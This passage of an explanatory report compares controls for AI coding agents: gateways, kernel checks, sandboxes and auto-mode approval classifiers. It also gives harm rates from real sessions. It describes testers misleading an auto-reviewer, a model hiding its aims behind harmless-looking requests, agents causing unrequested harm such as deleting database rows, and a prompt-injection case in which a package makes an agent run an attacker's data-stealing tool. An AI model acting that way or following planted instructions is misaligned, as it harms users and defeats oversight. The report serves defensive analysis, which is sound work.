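To test part of this analysis, the researchers ran a fixed script of 15 actions under each arrangement while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A control inside the kernel checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Running both would have left one action unchecked, a type of network message that the kernel control did not yet cover.

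The two kinds of control also have access to different information. A check in the agent program can read the user's request and the purpose of a call. A check in the kernel can detect that a process opened a file but not why, and it has to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the computer. The script covered only four of the 15 paths, so the conclusions about the rest are based on the designs. "Checked" here means only that a gatekeeper had the chance to decide, not that it decided well.

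Codex's sandbox addresses the same problem differently. About 93 percent of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached the reviewer, but the sandbox limited what they could do. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own use of Codex also has a network policy, which permits expected sites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Logs record each request, decision and result, and when security software raises an alarm, another AI agent reads them to work out what Codex was trying to do. Such limits still apply when the reviewer approves a command it should have rejected.

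### Harm in real sessions

None of these tests measures how much harm reaches users. Anthropic came closest by comparing manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level.

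This agrees with the tester study and comes from people's real projects. But the users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that they left auto mode and checked each call by hand whenever a session touched live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will have more chances for serious damage, and the difference between the modes will partly reflect the work rather than the reviewer. Session length may have the opposite effect. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

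The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions in each mode were flagged. If its systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage would then disappear. An experiment that randomly assigned users to a mode would show whether the advantage is real.

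### What the companies leave to people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The company still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Its engineers conceded in March that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt.

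Trębacz and colleagues report that human and AI testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect a reviewer of this type ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against treating Auto-review as protection from a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could submit harmless-looking requests or do damage inside the sandbox.

Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files with a named tool before running the tests. The tool belongs to the attacker and sends the user's data away. The command looks like routine preparation, it serves the user's request, and nothing in its text is dangerous. Willison would instead run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

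The companies that Vorwerck interviewed mostly use fixed rules to block what must never happen, a model to make routine decisions, and a person to make only a few decisions a day, so that the person has time to read each case. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban recursive deletion and leave the classifier to judge the rest. One of these engineers lets agents run experiments overnight but personally checks every comment that an agent writes on a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.
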